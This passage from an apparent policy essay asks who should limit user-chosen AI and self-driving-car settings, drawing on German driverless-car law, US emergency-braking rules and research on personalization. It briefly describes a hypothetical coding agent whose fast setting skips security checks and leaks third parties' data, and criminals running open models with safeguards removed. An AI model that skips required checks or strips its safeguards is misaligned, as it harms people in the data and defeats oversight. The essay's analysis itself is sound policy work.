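Kirk and colleagues propose a clearer division. They define a personalized model as one whose output depends on who is using it. An ordinary language model chooses each word according to

*p*(next word | previous words), and a personalized one according to *p*(next word | previous words, user).

That definition doesn't protect anyone else, so Kirk and colleagues add three layers of limits. The outermost is the law, which bars companies and users from personalizing a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide, for example. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits on output that is legal but risky or controversial. One developer might allow far-left or far-right models while another permits only centrist ones. Within both sets of limits, users control the rest, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers.

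This works well for deciding what a model may write, but less well for deciding how an agent should work. A law against dangerous content wouldn't cover the coding agent's fast setting, because that setting produces ordinary software. The decision would probably fall to the developer, who earns money by selling the setting. Kirk and colleagues themselves list profit among the motives that shape a developer's limits.

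### Work that considers third parties

Some recent research on personalization focuses on whether users get what they want. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models AI companies that compete for users with different goals. Under a condition on how the companies' goals relate to the users', every user ends up as well off as with a fully aligned model, even if no company shares any user's goals. If the companies can't tailor models to individuals, the guarantee needs a stronger condition. Personalization therefore benefits users, but it also makes the treatment of third parties depend more closely on how much each user cares about them.

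*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) would let users choose tone, format and length. On value-laden topics, it would allow personalization only if the system is open about it, the user controls it, and developers prevent it from reinforcing bias. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that could harm users or third parties would be the same for everyone.

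The word "could" is too broad, because even the cautious coding agent leaks data once in 1,000 jobs and so could harm third parties. A minimum standard, meaning a level of protection for third parties that every version must meet, has to specify how much risk is too much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls this limit a risk tolerance and recommends eventually expressing it as probability multiplied by severity, as some other dangerous industries do.

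For example, suppose a regulator allows the coding agent to cause up to two hours' worth of expected damage to third parties per job. If a leak from a clinic does 1,000 hours' worth of damage, the cautious setting causes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 hour of expected damage per job, which is within the limit. The fast setting causes 10 hours, which is over it. If a leak from a bakery does only 10 hours' worth, even the fast setting causes just 0.1 hours, so the bakery could use it. Whether a setting is legal could therefore depend on the customer, and the seller would need to know what data the agent will handle.

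The law has long had to balance loyalty to a customer against fairness to outsiders when people act on someone else's behalf. An agent must put its principal's interests ahead of its own, but *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why the law can't favor principals in every respect. If it did, a principal could keep the good contracts its agent made and disown the bad ones, leaving the other side with the losses. Courts therefore also consider what the other side knew about the agent's authority. This would help a supplier who bargains with a retailer's AI agent, but not the people in the coding firm's database, who never deal with the agent.

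### Germany's law on driverless cars

Germany has already taken some of these choices away from buyers and manufacturers. In 2016, its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 rules. Under Rule 4, governments should balance personal freedom of choice against "the freedom of others and their safety". Under other rules, a car that can't avoid a crash must sacrifice property or animals to protect people, and it may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

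The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't, which resembles Hübner and White's objection to a car that swerves into a café.

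The Autonomous Driving Act took effect on July 28, 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). Its provisions are now part of the country's road traffic law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They require an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, it must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority.
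- If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

The Act doesn't specify whether a car may hit one person to save five, and parliament left out the commission's rules on offsetting victims and on uninvolved people. The Act also didn't settle whether the car could put its passengers first. Under a 2022 decree, a car that can protect its passengers' lives only by endangering people outside may not give those people less protection than its passengers. This appears to rule out any setting above 0.5 on Contissa and colleagues' Ethical Knob, but not a setting that sacrifices the passenger.

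Neither rule specifies how much room a car should leave a cyclist on an ordinary day, when most of the risk arises. The Act partly governs ordinary driving, because it requires the car to obey traffic law by itself. If the car can continue only by breaking the law, it must stop somewhere safe. It must also check any maneuver that its human supervisor orders from outside, and refuse any that would endanger other people. Under a comparable rule, the coding agent would have to stop and report a problem when it could meet the firm's deadline only by skipping a legally required check.

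The manufacturer must still let owners decide how the car stores and transmits data from autonomous driving, but owners have to keep certain records, including speed and software version. Someone pursuing a claim after an accident can demand the relevant records from the owner to find out what happened. So the law leaves owners a choice about privacy, which mostly affects them, but restricts a choice that endangers others.

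These provisions cover only vehicles that need no driver and operate in approved areas. The government's explanation gives shuttle buses and goods transport as examples. The provisions don't restrict a speed profile in a car like Tesla's, which a person has to supervise.

### From optional extra to legal requirement

Legislators can also require a feature that buyers once chose. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when a crash is imminent, and the pedestrian version protects people who had no part in buying the car. When the regulator NHTSA announced a rule on automatic braking in 2024, it said the rule would make the feature standard "rather than a luxury".

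*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the rule covers nearly all new cars and light trucks. These vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected it to prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year. The main carmakers' association argued that the rule would annoy drivers, raise prices and do little for safety, and challenged it in court in January 2025.

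The legal deadline for most manufacturers is September 1, 2029, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirmed. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving it to September 1, 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension isn't final, and the public has 60 days from publication to comment. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. If the estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right and carmakers use all the extra time, the delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths.

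NHTSA attributes the delay to the technology improving more slowly than it expected. Almost all new cars already have some automatic braking, but in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems didn't consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Requiring the feature by name would therefore achieve little. An AI developer could similarly include a "security review" in every tier but make it very brief in the cheap one. A minimum standard should measure how often the agent leaks data, rather than check whether it has a particular feature.

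### Five criteria

Whether customers should control a setting depends on who it could harm, whether those people agreed to it, whether money can compensate them, whether the harm is reversible, and whether anyone can check what the setting does.

| Setting | Who bears the cost? | Did they agree? | Can money compensate them? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can anyone check the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
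| Tone toward the user | The user | Yes | Rarely necessary | Usually | Yes, by reading the replies |
| Political slant | The user and, slightly, other citizens | Only the user | Hardly, because the harm is so spread out | Slowly, if at all | Partly, with test questions |
| Risk profile of an investment agent | The user | Yes, if they know the odds | No one else owes them anything | Not past losses | Yes, with tests |
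| Risk profile of a coding agent | People in the database | Usually not | Partly | Not once their data is public | Yes, with tests |
| Cyber assistance | Whoever comes under attack | Only if they asked for a test | Rarely, because attackers hide | Sometimes | The user's identity, but hardly their purpose |
| Driving style | Passengers and other road users | Only passengers | For some injuries, but not for a death | Not serious injuries | Yes, from the car's records |

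The most important question is who a setting could harm. If it could harm only an adult who understands it, the answers to the other questions give little reason to interfere. Users should therefore be able to choose the tone, as long as they are the only readers. Kirk and colleagues imagine someone adapting a model to write misogynistic comments and post them online, which could harm women who had no say in how the model was set.

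Political slant is harder to decide on. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalized models could divide people into groups that rarely encounter each other's views. One user's choice has almost no effect on anyone else, but millions of such choices together might. If users couldn't choose, though, a company or government would have to pick a single slant, or a single idea of neutrality, for everyone, which would give it a great deal of influence over public opinion. Letting users choose while requiring accurate facts and a visible label seems less dangerous.

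If a setting could harm other people, their agreement can make it acceptable. Attacking a company's network is a crime unless the company agrees to it, which is a good reason for vetted access to cyber assistance. Agreement is much harder to get for the coding agent. Suppose a clinic offers 1,000 patients a discount for accepting the fast setting, and 900 say yes. If all 1,000 patients' records are in one database, a leak would also expose the 100 who didn't agree, so the clinic would have to use the cautious setting or store their records separately.

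Compensation is a weaker justification than agreement because it comes after a harm that nobody agreed to. It works best for losses that money can replace, such as a damaged bumper, and it requires somebody to discover the harm and pay. When the damage is permanent, as with a death or published medical records, prevention is usually better than a promise to pay.

None of this works unless someone checks that each setting changes what the AI system does. *AlphaAgents* (2025) tested AI agents that evaluate stocks. One agent recommended selling a company's shares when instructed to be risk-averse and buying them when instructed to be risk-neutral. But risk-seeking instructions produced almost the same output as risk-neutral ones, so the researchers left them out of the final evaluation. A customer choosing among those three labels would in effect have had two choices. A regulator should therefore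 test what an agent does, as Sun and colleagues did, instead of reading its instructions.

Some settings combine a harmless choice with a harmful one. A driving profile can change both how sharply the car accelerates, which mostly affects the passengers' comfort, and how far it exceeds the speed limit. A coding agent could finish sooner by using more computing power, which the customer would pay for, or by skipping checks, which would put strangers at risk. Sellers could separate these into two controls and let customers freely adjust only the harmless one. Customers would keep much of what they want from a "fast" setting, and any request for the harmful part would be obvious.

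### Who should set the limits

Developers know their systems best and can change them within days, but they profit from the settings they would be restricting. They have also said little about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which AI companies explain how they handle catastrophic risks. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while all the others scored below 10%. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but no company combined severity with probability. Companies that haven't done this for catastrophes probably shouldn't be relied on to set an acceptable leak rate for a coding agent.

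Legislatures have a better claim to decide what strangers must put up with, because they can bind every seller and voters can replace them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that, in principle, regulators should set risk tolerances through democratic procedures, and that developers should consult the public in the meantime. But legislation can be slow to take effect. Congress ordered standards for crash-avoidance technology in November 2021, and the braking rule may not bind most carmakers until September 2031. If an AI law took that long, any particular checks it prescribed would be out of date well before they applied, though a limit on how much harm an agent may do could last longer. Legislatures can also avoid hard questions, as Germany's did on how the number of victims should count.

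Public panels could help with those questions, since they concern values more than technology. *Positive Alignment* (2026) presents a few existing projects as ways to turn public deliberation into model behavior. A panel's membership matters a great deal. The German commission included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the country's automobile club and a bishop, as well as professors and a consumer advocate. No member represented an organization of cyclists or pedestrians. A panel chosen by lot would probably include some people who don't drive, but a company or legislature could still ignore its advice.

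If the public is asked directly, a legislature may need to protect some people from the majority's preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked over two million people online whom a self-driving car should save. Most wanted it to save the larger group, and German law leaves open whether it should. They also tended to favor the young over the old, which German law forbids a car to do. A rule based on that survey would have given older pedestrians less protection.

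Surveys about who should decide are less informative. Few readers in Robohub's poll wanted manufacturers to decide, but the Americans whom Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed were also unenthusiastic about legislation. Both surveys were about rare crashes, and people might feel differently about a clinic's software.

Professional bodies can add detail that a general law lacks. *Positive Alignment* argues that a model should meet the standards of the role it fills, so an AI tutor would follow the ethics of teaching and an AI mediator would have to be impartial. These standards often protect outsiders as well as clients. Agency law similarly requires agents to act with the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". For a coding agent working with medical records, this could mean running the same security checks as a competent engineer. But many countries don't license software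 engineers, so no professional body there could stop a careless one from working. Professional standards would be more effective if a law required sellers to meet them.

### Will customers go elsewhere?

A limit may just send customers to a seller who ignores it. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that several openly available models nearly matched the best commercial ones at much lower cost, and anyone who downloads such a model can modify it. Security companies have reported since 2023 that criminals sell subscriptions to chatbots built on open models without safeguards.

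How much this matters depends on who leaves and what they switch to. Suppose 1,000 firms each run 1,000 jobs a year on the fast setting, causing 10,000 leaks. A new law requires the cautious setting. If every firm complied, there would be 1,000 leaks. Now suppose instead that 200 firms switch to an illegal agent that leaks data in 2% of jobs. They cause 4,000 leaks and the other 800 firms cause 800, for a total of 4,800, which is still less than half the original number. With a share *s* of firms switching, the total is

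1,000 + 19,000 × *s*, which is below 10,000 as long as *s* is less than about 47%.

The law would make things worse only if nearly half the firms broke it. That seems unlikely among ordinary businesses, which have customers and insurers and can be found by regulators. Saving four hours on a job is rarely worth the risk of a lawsuit, and most firms that broke the law would also lose technical support.

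The objection is much stronger for cyber assistance, because the people most likely to switch to another model are the ones the limit is meant to stop. If all the attackers find an equally good model elsewhere, refusing them protects nobody, and the honest users who get refused are worse off. Refusal helps only to the extent that the alternative is weaker, slower or easier for the police to trace. A minimum standard is therefore better at preventing carelessness than deliberate attacks, so defenders also need better security to stop those attacks.

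A legal standard can be useful even when some people evade it. A court can compare a firm's conduct with the standard, so a clinic that downloaded a reckless agent couldn't easily claim to have taken normal care. The standard also protects careful sellers from losing business to competitors that legally sell riskier settings. Berkey's excuse for carmakers who copy a rival's selfish car would be much weaker if no rival could lawfully sell one.

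Modified products are harder to control. In Germany, a manufacturer that discovers tampering with a driverless vehicle must tell the authorities immediately and take action. The developer of an open AI model may never learn that somebody has removed its limits, so enforcement would have to focus on the firm that uses the modified model.
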